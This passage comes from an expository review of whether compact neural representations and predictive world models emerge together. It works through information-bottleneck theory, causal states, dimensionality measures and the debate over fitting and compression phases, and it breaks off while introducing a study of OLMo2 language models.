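# Compression and predictive modelling in neural representations: whether they emerge together, and why compression is cheap to learn

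## What compression, prediction and world model mean

A neural network turns each input into a pattern of activity across its internal units, called a representation. Networks that learn to predict (the next word of a text, the next frame of a video, the next reading of a sensor) often finish training with compact representations, in which the activity of hundreds of units varies along only a few independent directions. Many researchers in machine learning and neuroscience take this compactness as a sign that the network has built a model of whatever produces its data, because the process behind a signal usually has fewer variables than the signal itself. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on what "compression" and "model" mean, and both words have several meanings in this literature.

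In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) simulated systems with three hidden variables, such as the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solution circles two lobes without ever repeating. At each time step, they multiplied the three hidden values x by a random matrix R and added noise ε to produce a 10-dimensional signal, X = Rx + ε. They trained a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so retains a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the signal's next value. The network's 500 recurrent units had fixed random connections, and training adjusted only a 10-unit layer behind them and a linear readout. The 10-unit layer's activity had only about three dimensions, which lined up with the true hidden variables.

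The evidence that the network has modelled the system, rather than only compressed its input, is mixed. It also predicted signals from systems absent from its training, which a table of memorised sequences could hardly do. But its three dimensions of activity are weak evidence of a model. The ten input numbers all derive from three, so a layer that merely copied the signal would also show three dimensions plus noise, without modelling anything. Training did have some work to do to get back to three, because the recurrent units mix and bend the signal before it reaches the trained layer. Rajpal and Goodman also report that their network cannot run in a closed loop, using its own predictions as input. It therefore follows the system well from one step to the next but cannot generate the system's behaviour.

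### Short codes for data

Compression in the everyday sense means re-encoding data in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore them exactly, as a zip program does with a file. It depends on prediction because an efficient code gives short codewords to likely events. If a predictor gives an event probability p, the ideal codeword length is −log₂ p bits. An event predicted at 0.5 takes 1 bit, one predicted at 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one predicted at 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits.

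*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) turns language models into working compressors with arithmetic coding, which stores a whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, each as wide as the predicted probability of one possible first symbol, and keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred. It then divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and repeats this for each later symbol. In the paper's example, the predictor gives the letter A a probability of 0.45 and the letter I, after A, a probability of 0.6, so the interval after these two letters is 0.27 wide. Good predictions leave a wide interval, which takes fewer binary digits to specify, roughly −log₂ of its width. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) puts the overhead for a complete message at less than 2 bits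 above the ideal.

The expected code length is the cross-entropy, which is the loss that engineers minimise when they train a language model. A lower loss therefore means a shorter expected code, so saying that a model compresses its data well is the same as saying that it predicts them well.

The decoder needs the predictor as well as the code, so strictly the bits that store the model's parameters also count towards the compressed size, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Adding 2 bytes for every parameter raised Llama 2's figure to 1,408.9%. The principle of minimum description length, which Qin and Zhang restate, judges an explanation by the length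 of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Ordinary training reduces only the second length, because the loss doesn't include the size of the model.

The loss also doesn't penalize activity that spreads over many dimensions. The equivalence of coding and prediction depends only on the probabilities a network outputs. If we add a thousand units to any trained network that respond to random mixtures of the input, and give them zero-weight connections to everything downstream, the predictions and code length stay exactly the same while the internal activity spreads over many more dimensions. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* makes the same point with measurements.

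That 2026 paper concerns networks that predict representations of data instead of the raw data. One of its tests uses a small artificial process for which four internal states are enough. A representation with eight states stores more information about the past than one with four (1.74 versus 1.34 on the paper's information measure), but it predicts the next step exactly as well.

Short codes and compact activity may still go together in practice. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, found the two highly correlated in pre-trained language models. The dimension of a model's representations of a body of text predicted how many bits the model needed to encode that text, though only some of the methods they tried for estimating dimension showed this relationship. They found the correlation in particular models and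 texts, and the coding identity does not explain it.

### Compact activity

Activity may be compact because it stores little about the input, or because it varies along few directions. These properties need different measures.

Researchers usually measure how much information a representation stores with mutual information, which is the amount that learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an input takes one of eight equally likely values, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty, and a unit fires only for the upper four. Seeing the unit's response leaves four possible values, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the unit carries 1 bit about the input. Independent quantities have zero mutual information. A representation has mutual information with both its input and the prediction target. Under the information bottleneck principle, it should keep the information about the input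 that is relevant to the target and discard the rest.

Estimating mutual information from the activity of many units takes assumptions. Rajpal and Goodman treat the activity as Gaussian, which gives a formula in terms of covariance matrices:

I(A;B) = ½ log ( |Σ_A| |Σ_B| / |Σ_AB| )

Here Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two quantities, Σ_AB is their joint covariance matrix, and the bars denote determinants. However, the formula detects only linear dependence. For example, if A is symmetric around zero and B is its square, A completely determines B, but the formula still gives zero.

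The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set, even if the set curves through a space of higher dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, although it takes a plane to contain it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, distinguish this local dimension from global dimension, which counts the straight directions that the whole set occupies.

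The most popular measure of global dimension is the participation ratio. An analyst computes the covariance matrix of the activity and takes its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along perpendicular directions. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

With variances of 8, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5 dimensions. The rank is 3, because it counts every direction with any variance. If all three variances were equal, the participation ratio would also be 3. A soft count is useful when a signal is noisy. The noise in the 10-dimensional signal above gives every direction a little variance, so the rank is 10, but the participation ratio barely changes. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, a 2025 tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a communication channel between two groups of neurons that formally has ten dimensions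 but effectively has close to two.

The participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can differ even when both are correct, so a claim that activity is three-dimensional is incomplete without the measure used. Rajpal and Goodman use a Lissajous curve as one of their test systems, in which three coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. The curve is a closed loop, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The three coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so its participation ratio is 3. The Lorenz attractor lies in three-dimensional space but has a fractal dimension of about 2.06.

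The estimated dimension also depends on sample size. Chun and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the naive estimate is roughly 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded units and γ the true dimension. With a true dimension of 100, 200 inputs and 200 units, the estimate is about 50. Comparing two networks on different numbers of inputs could therefore show a difference in compression that does not exist.

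A deeper limitation of the participation ratio is that it depends on variance, which does not measure importance. In the example with variances 8, 1 and 1, suppose we divide the activity along the strong direction by √8 and multiply the next layer's weights on that direction by √8. The network's output and the representation's mutual information with the input stay the same, but the participation ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.

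### Insensitivity to a network's own parameters

Compression has a further meaning, which concerns many networks at once. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because the details of the individual molecules hardly affect either. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, apply the same idea to networks and call it parameter-space compression. They train many networks that differ in fixed settings θ, such as the strength of the recurrent connections, and then ask how much the learned representation reveals about the settings behind it. Their score is

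Λ = 1 − (information about θ in the representation) / (information about θ in the raw activity)

with both amounts taken after the shared effects of the input and of the starting weights have been removed. A score of 1 means that the representation gives no detectable clue to the settings. At 0, it gives as much away as the raw activity does.

Λ compares the mutual information between each network's representation and the true hidden variables, not the representations themselves. A set of networks would therefore score 1 if they all captured the hidden variables to the same degree, whether well or badly. A representation also need not be small to be insensitive in this way, since a hundred-dimensional one could be the same in every network of the set. Rajpal and Goodman distinguish this insensitivity from state-space compression, which concerns how well a representation predicts its own future,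 and they find that the two rise at different points in training.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "world model". The blog post *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* describes a workshop panel in April 2025 at which well-known researchers gave substantially different definitions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, the term means a component that predicts the next state from past states and actions. Researchers who study language models tend to mean internal activity from which they can read facts about the world. Makers of video generators often apply the term to any model whose frames look physically right.

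A good prediction score does not show that a network has a world model in any of the stricter senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could write a lookup table that perfectly predicts the next tic-tac-toe board from the sequence of moves, yet it would be odd to say that the table models the game. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a software platform for testing world models, adds that accuracy on familiar data does not show that the learned dynamics would stay accurate after an intervention or support long-range planning.

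Li and colleagues propose criteria that an experimenter can test. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The room is the world, a camera turns it into input, and a network turns the input into motor commands. The network's activity contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps that activity to a simplified state of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. To keep out trivial cases they add conditions:

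- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads the position straight off the camera image.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads it off the motor commands, since otherwise the task itself would have forced the network to represent it.
- It is *causal* if the network's output depends on it, at least in some respect.

Their example of a causal model is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed that unit at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another.

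These criteria deliberately cover only the present state of the world and not how it changes, which is too little for a network that predicts a signal over time. A list of where the planets are tonight, for example, leaves out how they move. A fuller definition of a world model would be an internal representation that the network uses and that captures both the hidden variables generating the data and how they change. This definition has to allow for different formats. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* does so by requiring the hidden variables only up to a simple transformation, such as a linear one, so a network that stores rotated coordinates still captures position.

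### Why decoding the hidden state proves little

Most evidence for world models begins with a probe, a simple function that an experimenter fits to a network's activity to predict some fact about the world. If the probe succeeds, the fact is decodable. Li and colleagues' criteria require more than decodability, and the 10-dimensional signal shows why. For any one sequence, the hidden variables are already a linear function of the input, up to noise, so a probe on the raw signal would find them without a network. But no single probe on the input could find them in every sequence, because Rajpal and Goodman drew a new matrix R each time. A single probe on the trained layer that worked for all the matrices would therefore be much better evidence of learning than a separate probe fitted for each.

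The input may contain enough information to recover the hidden state even when it seems too limited. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which shows that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n variables, up to a smooth distortion. The Lorenz system has three variables, so seven readings of one quantity are enough. Even with random, untrained connections, a recurrent network keeps a trace of recent readings, so some of what a probe finds in it may not result from training.

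Another problem is that even a linear probe has a good chance of fitting some simple fact when it can combine hundreds of units. Following earlier work on probing, Li and colleagues suggest fitting the same kind of probe to a random function of the input as a control. If the control does as well, the trained network has added nothing that the probe can detect.

A decodable fact may also play no part in the computation. One group of units could hold a perfect map of the room while the motor commands depend entirely on another group. The only way to find out is to change the map and see whether the commands change. Even then the answer may be mixed. One test case is a network built like a language model and trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, whose activity encodes the state of the board. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025)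 see only weak evidence that this encoding drives the network's predictions, and they note a rival account on which what the network learned amounts to a large bag of heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello study, regard the internal board as real but accept that the network also relies on brittle heuristics. A world model can apparently explain part of a network's behaviour while cruder rules explain the rest.

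### What it means to emerge together

"Emerge" has more than one meaning. In much writing on language models, an emergent ability is one that appears suddenly as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues reject that usage and reserve the word for a new, coarser description of a system that still predicts the system's behaviour, whether or not the description appears suddenly. For compression and world models, the question is whether they develop together during training, even if both develop gradually.

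Compression and predictive modelling might emerge together in time, meaning that the network's activity becomes compact during the same part of training in which the hidden variables become decodable and useful. Plotting both quantities over training helps test this, but the curves are weak evidence of any closer connection, because a network changes fastest early in training, when almost everything inside it is changing.

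Compression and predictive modelling might instead occur in the same networks, so that across a collection of trained networks, the more compact ones would also model the data better. This could be true even if networks always became compact long before they modelled the data well. It could also have an uninteresting cause, such as longer training improving both.

The strongest claim is that compression and predictive modelling have the same cause, so whatever pushes a network to model its data also makes its activity compact. Observation alone cannot establish this, so an experimenter has to change something and see whether both change. The experimenter could remove the narrow layer, alter how far ahead the network must predict, or scramble the training target so that there is nothing left to model. If the activity still becomes compact when the target is scrambled, at least some of the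 compression has a cause other than modelling.

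## Why good prediction permits compression but does not force it

A good theoretical argument supports the idea that compression and predictive modelling have the same cause. Predicting a signal requires only the parts of its past that affect what comes next. If two histories lead to the same expectations about everything that follows, a predictor can treat them as one without predicting any worse. A network that ignored every irrelevant difference between histories would have compact activity that tracked the state of the process behind the signal. Pressure to predict well would then produce both the compactness and the model.

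All of this is true of an ideal predictor. It does not follow that training a network to predict will produce one.

### The smallest sufficient summary

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, formalize the argument for sequences of symbols whose statistics stay the same over time. Any method of prediction sorts the possible histories into groups and makes the same forecast for every history in a group. Shalizi and Crutchfield place two histories in the same group exactly when each possible future, of any length, has the same probability after either history. They call these groups causal states.

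They prove that the current causal state predicts the future as well as the entire history does, and that no other grouping of histories that predicts this well is simpler. They measure simplicity by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about which group the current history belongs to. Any grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and simplicity is the same grouping, except possibly for histories that have zero probability. The causal state is what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic.

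A small example shows how much a predictor can discard. Suppose a process emits 0s and 1s and has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.2 in state A and 0.6 in state B. It starts in A and switches state only when it emits a 1. All 1,024 binary histories of length 10 can occur, but the future depends only on the current state, which is A if the history contains an even number of 1s and B if it contains an odd number. The histories therefore form two causal states of 512 histories each. The full history has an entropy of about 7.8 bits, compared with about 0.8 bits for the causal state.

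A network that kept only the causal state would be compact, and it would have a world model in the fuller sense because it would hold the hidden variable and update it correctly with each new symbol. Merging histories that predict the same future also helps when data is limited. A run of ten 1s turns up about once in 40,000 samples, so a predictor that treats every history separately has little evidence about what follows that run. A predictor that merges histories has only two probabilities to estimate and can use all the data to estimate them.

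### When the hidden state is uncertain

In this example the symbols reveal the hidden state exactly, but usually a predictor can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, given the symbols so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins partway through starts with a probability of one third for each position in the pattern.

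The observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities and x is the symbol just seen. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the unscaled new probabilities, and dividing by this total makes them sum to 1. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. It could be the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 1 (probability 1/6). After rescaling, the observer assigns probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, only one position fits, and the observer knows that a random bit comes next.

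A process can have many more belief states than hidden states. Mess3, one of the processes that Shai and colleagues use, has three hidden states, but its belief states form a fractal with infinitely many points. Prediction typically takes a larger mechanism than generation, because a predictor also has to work out which state the generator is in. The belief states still fit in a space with few dimensions. In Mess3, each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so only two values are free and all the belief states lie in a flat triangle.

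Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They then used linear regression to look for the belief states in its 64-dimensional final-layer activity, and found a plane in which the fractal appeared. The fractal emerged gradually over training and vanished when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input. This is good evidence that next-symbol prediction can produce a representation of belief states, but it is not evidence of compression, because regression finds the plane that fits best and does not measure how much activity lies outside it. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the belief states to update its predictions.

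### Putting a price on stored information

Summaries as small as two states are rare in real data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, presents the information bottleneck as a response to the fact that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. The method looks for a representation Z of the input X that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

where Y is the target. The term I(X;Z) is the representation's mutual information with the input, so making it smaller means compressing more. The term I(Z;Y) is its mutual information with the target, and it has a minus sign because better prediction should lower the total. The positive number β sets how many bits of storage a bit of prediction is worth. As *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains, only compression matters as β approaches zero, and prediction takes priority as β grows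 without limit. *The information bottleneck method*, which introduced the objective, does not single out any one trade-off as correct.

For the two-state process, let X be the ten-symbol history and Y the next symbol. Three possible representations score as follows, in bits:

| What Z stores | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The causal state | 0.81 | 0.097 | 0.81 − 0.097β |
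| The whole history | 7.76 | 0.097 | 7.76 − 0.097β |

Under an information bottleneck objective, storing the causal state scores better than storing nothing once β exceeds about 8.4, and it scores better than storing the whole history by about 7 bits at every β. The objective therefore directly rewards merging histories into causal states.

Ordinary training minimises only the prediction loss. Without I(X;Z) in the objective, the causal state and the whole history score exactly the same. With a very high β, their scores still differ because the 7-bit difference remains in the objective. Some researchers argue that ordinary training lowers I(X;Z) anyway, but they disagree about how to measure it.

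### Many perfect solutions

Suppose a lookup table for the two-state process has 1,024 rows, each giving the correct probability for one history. The table merges no histories, yet for histories of the length it covers, its expected loss is about 0.78 bits per symbol, exactly the same as a two-state predictor's.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove a general version of this point, the Refinement Lemma. Any grouping of histories that predicts as well as the causal states may split a causal state into smaller groups, but it cannot mix histories from different causal states (again ignoring histories with zero probability). Perfect prediction rules out some mergers but does not require any. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* also notes that many different groupings generally predict equally well. In the two-state example, any way of splitting either set of 512 histories predicts equally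 well, and just 20 histories can be sorted into groups in more than 50 trillion ways.

A network that predicts the two-state process correctly must still merge histories at some point. After ten symbols it has only two possible outputs, 0.2 and 0.6, so each of the 1,024 histories must lead to one of those values. But the loss depends only on the output, so the network could reduce the history to a single bit in its first layer, or carry all ten symbols through every hidden layer and merge the histories at the last step. An overparameterised network, which has far more adjustable parameters than the task needs, can implement either solution or many mixtures of the two. Similarly, the eight-state representation in the earlier example predicts exactly as well as one with four states.

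Therefore, if trained networks have compact hidden layers, reaching the minimum loss cannot explain why. Something else, such as a narrow layer or the path that training takes, must select among equally good solutions. Merging helps when data is limited, but this doesn't explain the compactness by itself, because merging lowers the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on data the network has already seen.

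### Same next symbol, different later ones

Next-step training might seem to allow too much merging as well as too little. In the repeating pattern of a 0, a 1 and a random bit, an observer who has seen 0, 1 and an observer who has seen 1, 0 both expect the next symbol to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the symbol after that, the first observer expects a 0 with certainty, while the second expects a 1 with probability 3/4. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor that only has to predict short futures could merge histories like these and be simpler than the causal states. Training to predict further ahead would penalise this merger at once.

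A recurrent network cannot merge the histories 0, 1 and 1, 0 without predicting worse later, even when it trains only on the next symbol. The network computes its new activity only from its previous activity and the latest symbol, so if its activity is the same after both histories, it stays the same when a 0 is added to each. But the next symbol must be a 0 after 0, 1, 0 and a 1 after 1, 0, 0. The network would make the same prediction in both cases and would be wrong at least some of the time. The merger therefore does not raise the next-symbol loss at first, but raises it one step later.

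The same reasoning applies however late the difference shows up. Shai and colleagues draw on computational mechanics for the general result that a recurrent network with the lowest possible next-symbol loss must carry everything about the past that helps predict the entire future. The result depends on the loss being that low. A real network could drop a distinction that matters only rarely, or only after a long delay, with little change in its loss.

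A transformer has more freedom because at each position it can use the activity at all earlier positions in its context, including the symbols themselves. It can tell 0, 1, 0 from 1, 0, 0 by rereading the three symbols, even if its final-layer activity was identical after the first two. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They propose that the necessary information must be present somewhere across the layers, but need not be in any particular one.

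Shai and colleagues tested this on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Regression did not recover the belief states well from any single layer, including the final one, but it did from the activity of all the layers joined together. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-symbol prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol, but spread them over several layers.

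Given this result, an analyst who measures compression only in a transformer's last layer could find strong compression and miss the network's model of the hidden state. That layer may be compact because the network no longer needs the hidden state and has kept only the next prediction.

### Which distinctions the data require

Some mergers do cost something, and Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out how much. He imagines that a text depends on some state of the world W. In his own experiments, for instance, the world state can be the language of the text. An encoding keeps some world states apart and merges others. A decoder then predicts the next token Y (a word or part of a word) from the encoded state and the context C, the text so far. For any encoding, the lowest loss that a decoder can achieve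 is

H(Y | C, W) + the average Jensen–Shannon divergence within merged groups

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the decoder knew the exact state of the world, so no encoding can reduce it. The second is the loss added by merging states. For each group of merged states, it measures how far their individual next-token predictions lie from the group's average prediction, with each state weighted by its probability. It is zero if the predictions are all the same. In the two-state process, merging A and B means the decoder always predicts a 1 with probability 0.3. This raises the loss from 0.784 to 0.881 bits, and the increase of 0.097 bits is the information about the next symbol that the causal state carried.

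The training data determine which states a model has to keep apart. If two states lead to different next tokens in contexts that occur in training, merging them raises the loss, especially when the difference is large or common. If they never lead to different next tokens in training, merging them does not raise the loss, even if they would lead to different next tokens in other texts. Dalla Riva shows the effect with small transformers trained to predict Lisp, a programming language that depends heavily on matching brackets. He tested whether they predicted correctly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained on code without brackets predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. Most theories of learning would predict this outcome, so it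 does little to support the formula in particular, but it shows how directly the data control what a network distinguishes.

The formula penalizes merging too much but not merging too little. Dalla Riva states in one proposition that an encoding with no excess loss preserves "all and only" the distinctions that the data support, but only the "all" follows from the theorem behind it, because any finer encoding also has zero excess loss. To select the coarsest encoding, he has to add a separate penalty for complexity, and he does not claim that ordinary training includes one.

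With a penalty on stored bits, splitting a group is worthwhile only if it improves prediction by more than the penalty for the extra bits. In the two-state process, a model would keep A and B apart only if the penalty were below about 0.12 bits of loss per bit stored. Above that, it would ignore the hidden state entirely. A small penalty removes only useless distinctions, but a larger one also removes real distinctions that help prediction a little, so further compression makes the network's model worse.

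The formula also has limited bearing on hidden activity, because Dalla Riva treats a trained network as merging two states when its outputs are the same for both in almost all contexts. The hidden layers could still encode a difference that never reaches the output. And the formula concerns the best possible decoder, not the one that training finds.

What a summary can safely discard depends on its purpose as well as on the data. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that an exact belief state is enough both to predict observations and to choose the best actions, provided the rules of the environment and the rewards are known. A summary that is enough only for prediction may not be enough for action. Suppose two boxes look the same in every observation, but one contains a prize that the agent never sees. A summary that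 merges the boxes predicts every observation perfectly but doesn't help the agent choose between them. Kim adds that passively observed data do not, without further assumptions, determine what would happen if the agent acted differently. A network could therefore compress the past perfectly for prediction and still lack much of what people want from a world model.

### Is understanding compression?

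Some researchers see a much closer connection between compression and modelling. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces this view through information theory and AI research. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin holds that "comprehension is compression". The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever argues that predicting text very well requires grasping the reality it describes. In his example of a detective story, common patterns in fiction might suggest the butler, but reliably predicting the culprit's name takes some understanding of the facts, lies and motives in that story.

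Queloz and Beckmann accept part of this. In their account, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts relate. The model makes prediction possible, and anything predictable no longer needs separate storage, so understanding leads to compression. Johannes Kepler, for example, reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. But compression can also happen without new understanding. A stenographer could have shortened Brahe's catalogue by copying it out in shorthand without learning anything about planets.

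Kepler and the stenographer both shortened a record of data, but shortening a record does not require compact activity inside a predictor. Queloz and Beckmann themselves think human theories are simple partly because people have to demonstrate what they understand and teach it to others. They expect a system trained only for accuracy to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to follow. They support this with a philosophical argument, not measurements of networks. If they are right, Kepler's three laws are a poor guide to what prediction alone produces.

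A compact representation may also be wrong. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) write in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that "compression can generate compact fictions." Suppose a lamp is lit whenever a heater is running, and a network learns to predict the room's temperature. The network could represent only whether the lamp is lit, which takes one bit and predicts perfectly until someone unplugs the lamp.

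Dittrich and Kinne believe that varied experience solves the problem. Each time the lamp and the heater disagree, a predictor that relies on the lamp makes errors, and correcting them takes extra bits. They call these extra bits an exception tax and expect it to grow roughly in proportion to the number of changes that break the shortcut. Representing the heater may take more bits at the start, but that number doesn't rise with each new situation. Beyond some amount of variety, the representation that tracks the real cause gives the shorter total description. They offer this as a framework with testable predictions, and it favours real causes only if the environment changes in ways that expose the shortcuts. If the lamp and the heater always agree in a dataset, there are no errors to correct, and the lamp predicts the temperature as well as the heater does.

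## Whether networks fit first and compress later

The path that training takes may determine whether a network reaches a compact or a sprawling solution, since the loss does not. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) made the influential argument that a network learns to predict its labels early, and then discards unneeded information about the input for most of training. On this account, compression comes after good prediction, and ordinary training produces it without an explicit penalty on stored information. Other researchers soon disputed the measurements behind the claim, but the idea has returned in studies of language models.

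### The original experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small classifiers on patterns of 12 binary digits, representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. All 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so identifying one took 12 bits. The yes-or-no labels came from a rule that gave the same answer however the sphere was rotated. The networks had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2. They learned by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using a noisy estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the error increases fastest.

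Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information each layer T held about the input X and the label Y at successive points in training. They plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y), in what they call the information plane, and repeated this for 50 random sets of starting weights. The layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase, during which the training error stayed low. The trained layers ended on or near the best trade-off that the information bottleneck principle allows.

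Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that noise in the gradient causes the compression. At first the average gradient is much larger than its random fluctuations, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. Once the error is small, the fluctuations dominate and the weights move randomly among settings that fit the labels about equally well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement maximises the remaining uncertainty about the input while keeping the error low. They also believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks do well on new data.

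Even if all of this were right, compression would not necessarily give the network a better model of its world. The 4,096 patterns fall into 64 groups, and the patterns within a group are rotations of one another. A layer that kept only the group would store at most 6 bits and would capture the symmetry behind the labels. But the most compressed layer that still solves the task would keep only the yes-or-no answer, which takes about 1 bit, and would lose the groups and most other information about spheres.

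### Bins and saturating units

The units in these networks used the hyperbolic tangent function (tanh), which maps any input into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal intervals, or bins, and recorded only which bin each unit's activity fell into. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an objection from Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues that the plots therefore show how much information the binned activity carries about the input, which can differ from how much the activity itself carries.

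A single unit can show how binned and exact mutual information differ. Suppose four equally likely inputs give the unit total inputs of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Its activity is about 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96. These values fall into four different bins, so the binned activity carries 2 bits. If training makes the unit's weights four times larger, the total inputs become 2, 4, 6 and 8. All four activities are now above 0.96 and fall into the top bin, which runs from about 0.93 to 1. The binned information drops to zero, but the exact mutual information is still 2 bits because the four activities still differ.

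A unit saturates when it is pushed to the end of its range in this way. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued that saturation causes the apparent compression. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) recounts the main evidence, that the characteristic curve in the information plane does not appear in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. In the example it would output 2, 4, 6 and 8, leaving the values as far apart as before.

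According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' method of estimating mutual information. The paper's own experiments again showed fitting followed by compression. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) restates the original claim. However, *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) lists a case in which compression happened during fitting, not after it. The critics also argued that networks can generalise without compressing, an argument that *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) credits to Goldfeld's group. If networks can do this, compression cannot be the general reason that they do well on new data.

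### Why the exact quantity is no help

Measuring the mutual information exactly would not settle the dispute, because the exact value is uninformative in these networks. A trained network without added noise is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. If each of the 4,096 patterns produces distinct activity in a layer, the activity identifies the pattern, and the layer carries 12 bits about the input. This is typically the case with both the random starting weights and the trained ones, so the exact curve would be flat.

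With continuous inputs, the exact mutual information between the input and a unit's activity is usually infinite, because each further decimal place of the activity narrows down the input and a noiseless real number has unlimited decimal places. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* reports the objection that mutual information between continuous variables is "in general ill-defined".

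An analyst can get a finite value that changes over training by using bins or by adding noise to the activity, but then the value depends on that choice. Suppose a unit's activity follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and the analyst adds Gaussian noise with variance s. The noisy activity then carries

½ log₂ (1 + 1/s)

bits about the original activity. With s = 0.01 this is 3.3 bits, and with s = 0.0001 it is 6.6 bits, for exactly the same network. If we double the unit's activity and halve the next layer's weights on it, the network's output stays the same but the estimate rises by about 1 bit.

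Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information because reversible transformations do not affect it, so two networks that store the same information in different formats get the same score. Making a tanh unit's weights four times larger is a reversible transformation. It leaves the exact measure unchanged, as it should, but changes the binned measure, so binning removes the property for which they chose mutual information. They recognise part of the difficulty, noting that for deterministic functions mutual information does not reflect how complex the function is, and propose adding a small amount of noise to fix this.

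Binned information falls when the activity patterns for different inputs cluster closely enough to share bins. This clustering matters to any later layer that cannot distinguish nearby values, and it may well accompany learning. But it does not show that the network has discarded any information about its input.

### Language models in the information plane

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in language models. Most of their evidence comes from OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. Binning every unit separately would take far too much memory at this scale, since the largest model they studied has 64 layers of 5,120 units. They used a softer method, which works as follows:

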